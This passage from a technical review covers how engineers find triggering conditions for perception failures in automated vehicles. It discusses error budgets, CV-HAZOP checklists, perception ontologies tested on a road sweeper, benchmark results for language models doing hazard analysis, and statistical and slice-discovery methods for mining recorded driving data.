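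Their main example is a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). It plans to brake gently at 1 m/s² and stop 5 metres short, but it can brake at up to 8 m/s². An interruption must last at least 1.97 seconds to cause a collision. The one-second miss that injures the pedestrian in the table is harmless here because the car can brake much harder than it plans to. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, fewer than 19 interrupted steps out of 150 cannot cause a crash. Longer interruptions can cause more severe crashes, and if they total more than 3.57 seconds, the impact can be fast enough for the highest injury class.

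The timing of an interruption matters as well as its duration. Solving the equations of Czarnecki and Kuwajima shows that the worst time for an interruption is near the end of the approach, when the car is moving at about 2.5 m/s and is 8 metres from the obstacle. In the model, the car speeds up during an interruption because it no longer detects anything ahead. An interruption at the start of the approach, 117.5 metres from the obstacle, can last about 6.9 seconds before the car is unable to stop in time. A limit of 19 steps is therefore cautious, because many sequences with more than 19 interruptions do no harm.

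The next component back is the tracker, which links detections from one image to the next and continues to report an object for a few images after the detector loses it. In an experimental driving system, the tracker bridged nine consecutive misses. The model therefore predicted that 16 consecutive misses would be safe, seven plus the tracker's nine. The researchers then ran the actual software in a detailed simulator and deleted detections at the worst moment, with 100 runs for each number of consecutive misses. With 23 misses there were no collisions, with 24 the car crashed in 17% of runs, and with 27 it crashed in all of them. The prediction was conservative, mainly because the simulated car accelerated less during the gap than the model assumed.

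From this, they derive a performance requirement for the detector in this scenario. Engineers must limit the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 consecutive frames, which is how long the car normally takes to stop. The test took 500 simulation runs and 7.5 hours on a desktop computer. They estimate that testing random error sequences without a model would have taken orders of magnitude more.

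The method also covers errors of degree, such as the poor estimate of the vehicle's own motion in the German team's loss scenario. In the model's braking formula, underestimating the car's speed by about 29% halves the braking. If this happened throughout the gentle approach, the car would overshoot its stopping point by less than 2 metres, which is within the 5-metre gap. A condition that makes the estimate 5% too low would therefore not be a triggering condition in this scenario, unless it occurs together with other errors.

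### Components without a safety rating

An analyst working down from a hazard may reach a component that the functional-safety team has already classified as uncritical. In the HARA under ISO 26262, the ratings for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3) determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. Low combinations receive the label QM (quality management) instead of an ASIL. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that many people wrongly assume that a QM component cannot cause SOTIF hazards.

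Their example is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the car is on a motorway-like road next to a motorway, the learned module that checks the operational design domain (ODD) may wrongly locate it on the motorway and offer the function. If the driver accepts, the car may leave its lane and hit another vehicle. The hazard is rated S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives QM. Under the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the driver is responsible for activating the function only where it is safe.

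Their SOTIF assessment gives the same S2 and C2 but reaches a different conclusion. Under ISO 21448, the team can drop only hazards that are harmless or generally controllable, so exposure does not affect this first decision. In the ASIL table, however, exposure determines the rating for S2 and C2, which would be ASIL A at E3 and ASIL B at E4. Abbaspour and colleagues then use a cause tree to trace the hazard to a possible learning problem in the module. In ISO 21448's terms, the parallel road is the potential triggering condition.

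One case is enough to show that a QM rating does not rule out a SOTIF hazard. The case does not show that the risk is unacceptable, because the paper only assumes that the estimated risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. The ratings measure the care needed against malfunctions, so they mislead a team that uses them to decide which components to leave out of the search for triggering conditions.

### Language models as analysts

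STPA produces a lot of text. Graubohm's 103 scenarios, for example, came from a single hazard. Several researchers have therefore proposed using large language models as assistants, including in the two 2025 STPA papers mentioned above. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models do a related task. Their benchmark, published in September 2026, contains 3,000 anonymised cases from industrial HARA work, all concerning one malfunction, unintended drive force, in different situations.

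In the first task, nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, had to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk in a given driving situation. In the second, they had to rate severity, exposure and controllability, which determine the ASIL, and propose a safety goal and a time limit for handling the fault. Each prompt included three solved examples. In a second version, the models also had to write out their reasoning before answering.

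Another language model graded the descriptions against those of experts, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the solved examples alone, all nine models scored at least 0.956 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for the causal chain of the hazardous event was 0.200. Wu's team concludes that the models produce plausible hazard descriptions and suit hazard exploration, which is more favorable than the causal-chain scores justify.

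The best macro-F1 for the ASIL was 0.261. Macro-F1 scores each class on the share of the model's labels that are correct and the share of true cases it finds, then averages the scores so that rare classes count as much as common ones. A simple set of rules based on speeds, road type and similar fields reached 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Two engineers had agreed on about 90% of the annotations before they resolved their differences.

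When the models wrote out their reasoning, they wrongly assigned QM to 41.0% of the cases that experts had rated ASIL A to C, compared with 14.9% when they did not. A safety team that relied on such ratings would drop many hazards that need attention.

Wu and colleagues describe two recurring types of error. In the first, the model omits context. For example, the experts described a car that accelerates unexpectedly on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead, but the model described a straight road and omitted the distance. The input as printed includes the distance but does not mention a slope, so the missing slope may not be the model's error. In the second type, the model misjudges controllability. It rated a road user crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down as C3, hardly controllable, while the experts chose C1. This error alone raised the result from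 ASIL B to ASIL D.

The benchmark covers malfunctions rather than functional insufficiencies, and it did not require models to find triggering conditions. The omissions still matter for finding them, because a triggering condition consists of such scenario details. On this evidence, a language model can suggest entries for a cause tree or a table of unsafe control actions, but an engineer has to check its causal reasoning and should not leave the ratings to the model.

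### The inside of a learned model

The main objection to top-down derivation is that it stops at the neural network. An engineer can read the planning software and work out which inputs would make it fail to brake, but cannot do the same with a network's parameters.

Defenders of the approach can reply that analysts need only the network's outputs and its operating context. Analysts can establish that 24 misses in 56 frames are dangerous without knowing why a miss occurs. In MoSAFE, the backward reasoning therefore stops at the learned component, and engineers run tests to estimate how often the dangerous pattern occurs in different conditions. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed uses of STPA on systems with learned components and found that the smallest unit in every study was an entire component. The survey calls this a gap and proposes an extension, DeepSTPA, which it demonstrates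 on an emergency brake trained by trial and error.

The reply holds for identifying hazardous outputs, but it is weaker for the last step, finding the condition that triggers them. The German team could name low sun because engineers know that it blinds cameras. If the network misses people under umbrellas only because of its training images, the team could not identify umbrellas as a triggering condition from a control structure.

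Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that developers always need this last step. Some causes are hard to describe, and proving a cause might require a second image that differs only in the suspected condition, which may be impossible to make. They propose grouping the expected conditions, for example by weather and type of object, and measuring the rate of dangerous error patterns in each group. Developers can use known triggering conditions to help choose the groups.

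This can be enough to estimate the risk, provided that the test images in each group resemble what the car will meet. It is less useful for reducing the risk. If a group called "pedestrians in rain" has too high an error rate and nobody knows that umbrellas are the cause, the developers can collect more images of rain in general or exclude rain from the ODD, but both are wasteful. The two researchers accept that knowing the cause can help correct a weakness and strengthen the safety argument.

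Setting limits on a detector's errors requires an output that people can interpret, such as a list of objects. Some newer driving systems consist almost entirely of neural networks, whose parts exchange internal numbers with no clear meaning. An analyst using MoSAFE can still determine which interruptions of braking are dangerous for such a car, but cannot translate them into limits on a detector's errors. The analyst then has to link missing braking directly to a triggering condition such as low sun.

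## Listing triggering conditions from how perception works

After tracing a hazard down to a wrong object list, an analyst must still find what in the world could make that list wrong. The bottom-up route starts with these causes. The analyst lists the stages of perception and the things that could disturb them, then combines the two lists. This search starts from how sensors and algorithms work and needs no hazard analysis, so its results are only potential triggering conditions.

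Xing and colleagues developed a method of this kind and tried it on their self-driving road sweeper.

### Two patterns of error

Perception can be divided into sensing and recognition. In sensing, the hardware receives a signal, such as light or reflected laser pulses, and turns it into raw data, such as an image or a point cloud. In recognition, software extracts features from the raw data and then identifies the target. A poor result at any of these four steps can affect all the later ones.

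In one pattern of error, physical conditions degrade the signal. With a camera in dense fog, the error develops as follows:

1. The fog bends and scatters the light on its way from a pedestrian to the camera.
2. The light that arrives is worse than the sensor can compensate for.
3. The image has the wrong brightness and too little contrast.
4. Some of the pedestrian's features are missing or distorted, so the algorithm cannot extract them.
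5. The software misses the pedestrian, assigns the wrong class or puts the person in the wrong place.

In the other pattern, the signal and the raw data are good, but the target's own features cause the recogniser to make mistakes. A pedestrian in a green coat may blend into a hedge, or a parked van may hide half of him. The software may also extract every feature clearly and still assign the wrong category.

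The two patterns need different remedies. A better camera may help in fog, but it will not make a green coat stand out from a hedge. For that, developers would need different training images or a sensor that does not depend on colour. The two patterns can also occur together, as when the sun is low behind a pedestrian in a pale coat. The coat already has little contrast with the sky, and glare reduces it further.

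In the model, information flows in one direction, from signal to object list. This suits the sweeper, which processes its camera and LiDAR data separately. It is less suited to a network that combines several sensors early, because an analyst then cannot easily trace an error to one sensor or stage.

### Sources and stages

Xing's team organises the two lists as ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of concepts, their properties and the relationships between them. One ontology covers triggering sources, meaning the things in the surroundings that can disturb perception. It has three groups:

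- **Interactive entities** are things that the vehicle must perceive and classify correctly, such as pedestrians, other vehicles and cartons on the road.
- **Disturbing entities** are things too small and light to matter in a collision, such as leaves and litter. The vehicle should ignore them.
- **Environmental modifications** are conditions that change the surroundings as a whole, such as the time of day, weather and airborne dust.

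Each concept has properties that could affect a sensor or an algorithm. For a vehicle, these include its surface material and colour, its shape from the sensor's viewpoint, its speed, and any accessories that make it look unusual. For rain, they include composition, density and drop size.

The other ontology covers the stages of perception and the properties that can suffer at each:

| Part of perception | Stages | Properties |
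|---|---|---|
| Sensing with an active sensor, such as LiDAR | Transmission, propagation, reflection and reception of the signal | Intensity, amount and noise of the signal |
| Sensing with a passive sensor, such as a camera | Reception of light | Brightness, contrast and purity |
| Recognition | Feature extraction, segmentation, classification and tracking | Variety, similarity, contradiction and visibility of features |

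Four relationships connect the triggering sources. One thing can hide another, weather or light can change a surface, a person or vehicle can carry something, and two things can look alike. Analysts combine sources through these relationships to build compound conditions. For example, rain covers a road with water, sunlight falls on the water, and the road reflects the light. An analyst with this ontology can therefore list the wet-road reflection before it appears in a test.

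### A dark carton in front of a LiDAR

The analyst combines the ontologies in a matrix, with the properties of a triggering source on one side and those of a perception stage on the other. For each pair, the analyst assumes the worst case of the source's property and enters plus or minus signs for its effect on the stage, using more signs for a stronger effect.

For a movable obstacle, such as a carton, the worst case of "surface material" is a material that reflects extremely little laser light. The row for the LiDAR's reflection stage then contains these entries:

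| Property of the carton | Signal intensity | Signal amount |
|---|---|---|
| Surface material | − − − | − |

The intensity gets the strongest minus because a LiDAR measures the light that comes back. If a white carton reflects 80% of the laser light and a dark one 5%, the dark one returns a sixteenth of the signal. For a carton larger than the laser beam, the returning signal falls roughly with the square of the distance, so the LiDAR can detect the dark carton only up to about a quarter as far away as the white one. The amount gets a weaker minus because some pulses may return too little light to register, which leaves fewer points on the carton.

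From this row, the analyst writes a potential triggering condition, "a carton made of low-reflective material on the road". The analyst also considers distance, since a faraway target makes most other conditions worse. The analyst then rates the condition from E1 to E4 for how probable the worst case is and from C1 to C4 for how critical the resulting perception error would be. A HARA uses the same letters, but its C stands for controllability.

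The worst-case assumption stops analysts from dismissing rain just because drizzle is harmless. But almost every property has some extreme value that defeats a sensor, so the assumption rules out very little. Analysts have to use the ratings, which are only qualitative, to remove conditions too improbable to matter. The matrix also doesn't give the reflectivity below which the carton becomes a problem. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that testers need such thresholds and that finding them will take more experiments.

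### The road-sweeper test

The sweeper is a level 3 vehicle for parks and campuses. A forward camera recognises pedestrians and cyclists, and two LiDARs detect kerbs and other obstacles. The vehicle should stop and wait if a pedestrian is ahead, and steer around any obstacle it detects beside the kerb. The ODD includes dry days, light rain and well-lit nights.

The researchers selected seven triggering sources, from which they derived the 87 potential triggering conditions: pedestrians, movable obstacles, roadside structures, leaves, litter, illumination and rain. They chose the 20 conditions for the field test as typical cases, not at random. An earlier STPA of the sweeper had found 16 hazardous events, and the researchers used two of them, driving on towards an obstacle and driving on towards a pedestrian. After three control runs with ordinary obstacles and pedestrians, they recreated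 the conditions with real objects on a campus road.

Fifteen of the 20 conditions had an effect on the vehicle's behaviour:

| What the sweeper did | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly hit the target before the safety driver intervened | 2 | Water droplets on the LiDAR |
| Behaved riskily after misclassifying a pedestrian | 6 | Strong sun behind a pedestrian at nightfall; leaves on the camera; a skateboarder; a person squatting at the roadside |
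| Hesitated to brake for a pedestrian | 5 | An umbrella hiding the person's head; droplets on the camera; a person sitting by the road |
| Behaved unexpectedly but without hazard | 2 | A billboard with a picture of a person; a pile of rubbish |
| Showed no unexpected behaviour | 5 | A streetlamp behind a pedestrian; leaves on the LiDAR; a low-reflective carton |

In the six cases of misclassification, the camera failed to identify the pedestrian, but the LiDAR detected a static obstacle. The sweeper therefore tried to steer around the person instead of stopping, which is dangerous if the person moves. When leaves partly covered the camera, the sweeper kept driving because it had no effective way to check whether its sensors were usable. In the cases of hesitation, the camera did not identify a distant pedestrian consistently. The sweeper began to steer around the person and braked only when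 close, or it stopped, started and stopped again.

The paper contradicts itself in several places. The text refers to nine conditions that caused hazardous events, but the two and six it has just described add up to eight, which is also the number in the table and abstract. The confusion over condition T20 matters more, because a reader can't tell which object the sweeper nearly hit. The list describes T20 as a low-reflective cloth covering the kerb, while the discussion describes it as a thin rod sticking out from the roadside, which is T19 in the list. The researchers' explanation, that a low-mounted LiDAR with only 16 beams misses thin objects higher up, fits the rod. If neighbouring beams were 2 degrees apart, the gap between them would be about 35 centimetres at 10 metres. The text also reports collisions where the table reports near-collisions.

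A strong effect in the matrix does not always lead to a hazard. The low-reflective carton had the strongest possible minus for signal intensity, yet it is not among the 15 effective conditions. The sweeper's low speed may explain this. At 10 km/h, with a delay of one second and gentle braking at 2 m/s², a vehicle stops within 5 metres, so it could stop in time even with a greatly reduced detection range. The same carton might be a triggering condition for a car at 100 km/h.

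The sweeper behaved riskily when traffic barrels hid a pedestrian's legs, but merely hesitated when the pedestrian's clothes were also similar in colour to the barrels. These two results are harder to explain because, by the method's logic, the similar clothes should have made recognition more difficult. Small differences in position or light could have reversed the expected order, and the researchers do not state how often they repeated each condition.

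The test shows that the method produces conditions that affect a real vehicle. It does not support the team's claim that the method is more complete than relying on experts, because nobody had experts draw up a list without the method for comparison. An experienced engineer would probably have thought of low sun and wet sensors anyway.

### Guide words

Engineers in the chemical industry have long prompted analysts in another way, with the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through a plant one parameter at a time and applies guide words to each. For example, applying "no" to the flow in a pipe prompts the team to consider what happens if the flow stops.

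*CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, applies this procedure to computer vision. It divides the path of information from the light source to the algorithm into seven "locations": light sources, the medium (such as air), single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has parameters, such as the transparency of the medium. The guide words include seven standard ones, such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than", and ten for deviations in space and time, such as "faster/slower".

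Two entries from the list show the steps:

| Step | Bright light | Blank surface |
|---|---|---|
| Location and parameter | Light source, intensity | Object, texture |
| Guide word | More | No |
| Meaning | The source shines more strongly than expected | The object has no texture |
| Consequence | Too much light in the scene | The object looks uniform |
| Hazard | Overexposure of lit objects | No reliable correspondences |

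The bright-light entry would lead an analyst to consider low sun. The correspondences in the other entry are matching points in the images from two cameras, which stereo vision uses to calculate distance. Points on the blank side of a white lorry look alike, so the software may match the wrong ones. In the list, "hazard" means anything that makes a vision system lose information. In ISO 21448 terms, such an entry is a potential triggering condition and is not yet linked to any vehicle behaviour.

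Guide words can prompt analysts to consider several kinds of triggering condition, whereas a worst-case assumption might prompt only one. An analyst who assumes that dark surfaces are the worst case for a LiDAR may stop there. Applying "more" to reflectance also raises the opposite case, such as a highly reflective sign that dazzles the sensor. Applying "other than" to a light source can raise the case of an unexpected pattern of light, such as sunlight through a row of trees.

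The 52 parameters and 17 guide words give 884 combinations. Some had no sensible meaning and others had several, and the published list has 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts worked on it for a year. Zendel (2023) reports in *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* that the list has since grown to more than 1,000 entries.

### From a general checklist to a usable one

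A list that covers every kind of vision system includes many entries that are irrelevant to any one system. Six experts reviewed the 947 entries for stereo vision, rejected 552 as not applicable and could not judge 106 from existing test images, which left 289.

*Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) found that analysts interpreted the same generally worded entry in considerably different ways. The researchers therefore wrote a specialised list of 117 entries for stereo vision, each with a description of what a test image must show. For example, "less" transparency of the medium became fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance.

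The specialised list is useful for checking test data. The team searched well-known stereo datasets and found only 48 of the 117 entries in them. The missing conditions included dried mud on one lens and a cloud of pollen or small leaves across the whole scene. A good average score on those datasets therefore provides no direct evidence of how a system performs with a muddy lens.

Some evidence suggests that the entries identify real difficulties. In the original study, experts outlined the regions of test images that contained a listed condition, and the researchers ran six stereo algorithms on three datasets. The share of wrong pixels was between 1.05 and 2.23 times as high in these regions as in whole images. Boxes of the same size at random positions had error rates close to those of whole images, so the higher rates were not merely due to examining smaller areas.

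These were conventional stereo algorithms, and none was a pedestrian detector. The 2017 study included one learned method, a network that compares image patches, and images with listed conditions were again concentrated among the harder images. But comparing patches is a much narrower task than recognising a person, so this result only weakly supports using the list with a learned detector.

### How fast combinations grow

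The lists consist mostly of single conditions, but accidents can require several at once. The number of combinations grows quickly:

| Conditions at once | From the sweeper's 87 | From the 947 checklist entries |
|---|---|---|
| One | 87 | 947 |
| Two | 3,741 | 447,931 |
| Three | 105,995 | About 141 million |

If one field test takes 15 minutes, testing the sweeper's 87 conditions one by one takes about 22 hours. Testing every pair takes 39 days around the clock, and testing every set of three takes three years. Many sets are impossible or pointless to test, but discarding 90% of the sets of three would still leave 110 days of testing. These figures also assume only one strength for each condition. Three levels of rain and three angles of the sun turn one pair into nine tests.

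Analysts can limit the work by adding conditions one at a time. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) analyse a robot vehicle that brakes for obstacles detected by LiDAR. They keep a database that runs from broad categories, such as weather, down to entries such as "heavy snow". In the first round, they add each entry on its own to a clear, dry scenario, which makes it easier to identify the cause of a problem. This round cannot reveal a problem that arises only when conditions such as dusk, drizzle and a smeared windscreen combine.

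A test that combines six conditions covers 15 pairs at once, but if the vehicle fails, the engineers do not know which condition or pair caused the failure.

Even a detailed entry can be too coarse. In the robot's analysis, heavy snow means visibility below 500 metres and more than 5 millimetres of precipitation an hour. The team worries that such snow could prevent the LiDAR from detecting an obstacle in time. The team's formula, with its values for a speed of 50 km/h, gives a safe braking distance of about 40 metres. Snow with a visibility of 400 metres and snow with a visibility of 30 metres both count as heavy, but the LiDAR may detect an obstacle 40 metres away only in the first. Splitting the entry would solve this but lengthen the list.

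Software can combine triggering conditions. Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, describe each condition by limits on measurable quantities. Heavy snow is limited to between 1 and 2,000 lux of light, and night to less than 1 lux. For "heavy snow during night-time", the stricter limit applies, so the test scenario has less than 1 lux. This saves engineers from modelling every combination separately, but the software can only reproduce effects they entered for the individual conditions. At night, for example, a car's headlights can light up the snowflakes in front of its camera, which happens neither in daytime snow nor on a clear night, so someone has to think of that effect and add it. The team considers the number of real-world triggering conditions infinite and impossible to cover manually.

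A list meant for estimating risk has an additional problem, because its conditions must not overlap. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception, uses conditions that divide a vehicle's drives into separate groups. An analyst can then multiply the probability of each group by its error rate and add the results:

*P(error) = Σ P(condition) × P(error | condition)*

Checklist entries can overlap, so a drive in low sun and drizzle fits two entries and would count twice. Splitting ten such conditions, each yes-or-no, without overlap can produce up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) groups, most of them with too few test images for a reliable error rate. *The missing link* therefore recommends filtering the CV-HAZOP entries by vision task, ODD and hazardous behaviour, and then merging those that remain. This makes the calculation manageable, but a merged group such as "poor light" can hide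 one condition with a very high error rate.

### Guessing what the network looks at

The bottom-up route works best for sensors, because engineers understand their physics. Xing and colleagues call a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm "impractical". Instead, they assume that recognition depends on features such as texture, colour, shape and spatial relationships, and they list what could change or hide those features. Their method therefore relies on guesses about which features the network uses to cover the learned stage.

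The field test supported the guesses. All nine conditions that the team assigned to recognition affected the sweeper, compared with six of the 11 assigned to sensing. One of the nine was a pedestrian whose umbrella hid his head, which an analyst could think of by asking what a pedestrian might carry.

Even so, the test does not show why the umbrella led to the network's error. A further test with an umbrella held high would help to determine whether the cause was the hidden head or a lack of umbrellas in the training images.

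The guesses are also biased towards conditions that make someone harder for a human to recognise, such as squatting, partial hiding and camouflage. But a network that relies on the stripes of zebra crossings to detect pedestrians may miss a person in full view on plain asphalt, and nothing about that person would lead an analyst to enter a minus in the matrix.

CV-HAZOP has a similar gap. It includes the algorithm as one of its seven locations, but its model is deliberately general, and its examples of how processing loses information include rounding errors. Such a model cannot cover behavior that a particular network learned from its training images. The checklist also stays the same when retraining changes the network's triggering conditions.

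## Finding triggering conditions in recorded data

A detector's errors on recorded drives may reveal weaknesses that no checklist includes. In the invented umbrella test, people with umbrellas in rain made up 24% of the missed pedestrians (60 of 250) but only 4.5% of the detected ones. An engineer who compared the two sets of images might notice the difference even if nobody had listed umbrellas.

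Real recordings contain many missed detections, often with familiar explanations such as distance or a parked van in the way. Engineers can build a statistical model of the known conditions and examine only the errors it does not account for. They can also use software to group errors with similar images, a method called slice discovery. Both approaches need ground truth, and neither can find a condition that never occurred during recording.

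### Testing a Bayesian network of known conditions

*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, by Adee and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern, takes the first approach with a LiDAR system. The test car had four laser scanners on its roof and drove mostly on European highways. A neural network turned the laser points into boxes, and an annotated object counted as missed if no detected box had a matching position.

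The method has five steps:

1. Experts draw a Bayesian network of the conditions they already suspect.
2. Software calculates its probabilities from 80% of the data, the training set.
3. A statistical test picks out scenes in the other 20% that are improbable under this network.
4. The experts inspect those scenes and propose new conditions.
5. They add a proposed condition to the network, recalculate the probabilities and check whether fewer scenes are improbable.

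In the experts' first network, three conditions influence whether the detector misses an object: occlusion (something hides part of it), truncation (part of it is outside the sensor's view) and reflection. Weather influences the road surface and the light, which influence reflection.

The formula for step 2 is a simple proportion:

*P(x | u) = M[u, x] / M[u]*

Here *u* is a combination of conditions, such as heavy occlusion without reflection, and *x* is an outcome, such as a miss. *M[u]* is the number of training objects with those conditions, and *M[u, x]* is the number of these that also had the outcome. An invented example has 99 training objects and occlusion as the only condition:

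| Occlusion | Outcome | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light or none | Missed | 3 of 75 | 4% |
| Light or none | Detected | 72 of 75 | 96% |
| Heavy | Missed | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Heavy | Detected | 18 of 24 | 75% |

In step 3, the software looks up the probability of each test object's outcome and calculates a p-value, the share of outcomes that are at least as rare. Since many objects' outcomes have the same probability, the p-value is a range. If *L* training objects had a less probable outcome and *E* had an equally probable one, the range runs from *L* / (*M* + 1) to (*L* + *E* + 1) / (*M* + 1), where *M* is the size of the training set.

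Suppose the detector misses a test vehicle in plain view. No training object had a less probable outcome and three had an equally probable one, so the range is 0% to 4%. The whole range is below the 5% significance level, so the vehicle scores 1. A missed vehicle that is heavily occluded has a range of 3% to 10%. Two of the seven percentage points in that range are below 5%, so it scores 2/7, or about 0.29. Detected vehicles score 0 in this example.

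The software flags a scene if its total score exceeds 5% of the number of objects in it. With ten vehicles, the limit is 0.5. One missed vehicle in plain view is enough to flag the scene, but a heavily occluded one is not, because the occlusion explains the miss well enough. With 30 vehicles, the limit is 1.5, and one missed vehicle in plain view is not enough, even if it is directly ahead of the car. The method therefore finds statistically unusual scenes, which are not always the most dangerous.

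### What the experts found

The software flagged about 3.7% of the test scenes on average. The number varied depending on how the data was randomly divided, and the two experts examined the divisions with the most flagged scenes. In the test for missed objects, they found at least one candidate condition in 33 scenes. They found none in 29 scenes, which they classed as acceptable random occurrences.

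The experts named traffic density and vehicle dimensions in 20 scenes each. They also named vehicle activity (whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving) in 11 scenes, labelling errors in eight, driving context (highway or urban) in seven, and cars loaded on a trailer in five. In all, they made 90 attributions in 33 scenes, nearly three per scene, so they rarely attributed a flagged scene to one cause. The experts did not inspect unflagged scenes for comparison. Dense traffic and large vehicles are common on highways, so the experts might have named both in many of those scenes too.

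Refitting the network provides a partial check. Adee and colleagues tested three of the candidates and also tried removing truncation:

| Change to the network | Outcome tested | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | Missed object | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
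| Add vehicle activity | Missed object | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Add driving context | Missed object | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Remove truncation | Missed object | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

Adding vehicle activity increased the number of flagged scenes, so adding a condition does not automatically reduce that number. This makes the drop for traffic density more convincing. However, the increase is only weak evidence against vehicle activity, because each added condition splits the training data into smaller groups. If the training set contains few parked vehicles with heavy occlusion and the detector missed none of them, the estimated probability of such a miss is zero, and the first such miss in the test set looks extremely rare.

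For driving context, the experts blamed the data, which contained 199,645 highway points and only 863 urban ones. These add up to 200,508, but elsewhere the paper gives the dataset's size as around 20,000 instances. It does not explain the tenfold difference, which may be a misprint or a different way of counting. By either count, the drives contained too little city traffic to settle the question of driving context. The paper also describes the proposal to remove truncation as valid in the text but invalid in the summary table. This discrepancy matters little because the number of flagged scenes barely changed.

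Labelling errors are not triggering conditions, but finding them lets the team correct its test data. Trailers, construction and the height of other lanes are more promising candidates, because an analyst could easily leave them off a list. The team could not test them because the dataset had no labels for them. The three conditions it did test already had labels, so someone had thought them worth recording before the search began. Testing a new condition requires going back to label the recordings for it.

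The method also assumes that rare scenes occur in the test set but not in the training set. Randomly splitting the same drives makes this unlikely, since a rare type of scene can end up in both sets. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest repeating the split many times.

### Sorting errors into groups

Slice discovery does not need a network of known conditions. A slice is a part of the dataset with a common description, such as "pedestrians with umbrellas", and the aim is to find slices in which the model performs worse than average. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, is an early example. It works in three steps:

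1. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Domino uses CLIP, a network that can embed text in the same way.
2. A clustering algorithm groups images that have similar embeddings and similar errors.
3. Software proposes a description of each group.

A person can also write the description by looking at the images in a group. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people get this right. Fifteen computer science students saw sets of 20 photographs from groups in which a network often failed to recognise an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some groups came from Domino, some from another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of errors. For each group, the students described where they thought the network performed poorly, for example on "broccoli on pizza".

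The researchers then looked for other images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for the object in general. By this measure, 73% of the descriptions were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

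Descriptions were no more reliable for groups whose images clearly belonged together, with at least 15 of the 20 matching the student's description. Of these descriptions, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for all groups from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms select the errors from among similar images and so misrepresent those images as a whole. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in red jackets, the same rate as for everyone else. An algorithm could still put all the missed pedestrians in red jackets in one cluster, and an engineer looking at it would blame the jackets. To avoid this mistake, the engineer also has to count the pedestrians in red jackets that the detector found.

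People also interpreted the same images differently. Three students described each group, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the groups from the two algorithms.

### Choosing the attributes first

Some researchers avoid unclear groups by deciding in advance which attributes may appear in a description. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, start with attributes suited to an ODD, such as age, clothing colour and occlusion. CLIP labels a cropped image of each pedestrian, and a search program looks for single attributes and pairs of attributes with high error rates. Every result has a readable description, and the method can reveal that two ordinary attributes are a problem together, but it cannot find a weakness involving umbrellas unless someone has listed umbrellas as an attribute.

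The team applied the method to a detector trained on BDD100k, a driving dataset with many night scenes. They first removed pedestrians who appeared small in the image, because size would otherwise have dominated the search. The worst of the top five slices contained 14% of the pedestrians and had an estimated miss rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak slices.

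Wrong labels from CLIP can hide a weakness. On BDD100k, CLIP recognised only about 30% of the pedestrians in bright clothing. Gannamaneni's team therefore estimates the true error rate from the observed ones. If *p* is the share of "umbrella" labels that are right and *q* the share of "no umbrella" labels that are right, the simplest version of the correction is:

*P(error | umbrella) = [q × P(error | labelled umbrella) − (1 − p) × P(error | labelled no umbrella)] / (p + q − 1)*

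Suppose the true miss rates are 12% with an umbrella and 2% without, and that *p* is 0.70 and *q* is 0.98. The observed rates are then 9.0% and 2.2%, because each labelled group includes some pedestrians who belong in the other. Putting these into the formula gives (0.98 × 9.0 − 0.30 × 2.2) / 0.68 = 12%, the true miss rate with an umbrella.

In a test on celebrity photographs, a network failed to recognise women in hats as people in 69% of cases. The rate estimated from CLIP's labels was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. The correction can also overestimate the rate, as it did for people with hats and no beard, where it gave 69% and the true rate was 51%. It assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that they are sometimes related. For example, a blurred pedestrian could be difficult for both networks.

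*HiBug2* (2025), by Chen, Zhao and Xu, uses a GPT model to generate the attributes and labels. The paper treats wrong labels as a minor problem, on the grounds that a few misplaced images do not change a slice's average. This reasoning holds only if few images are misplaced. In the celebrity photographs, CLIP put 7,393 images in the slice of women in hats, but only 2,947 of the photographs showed a woman in a hat, so at least 60% of the slice was wrong. A better labelling model would reduce the problem, but a team can confirm this only by checking a sample of labels by hand.

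### Descriptions from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. In slice discovery, it can describe relationships that simple labels miss, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person.

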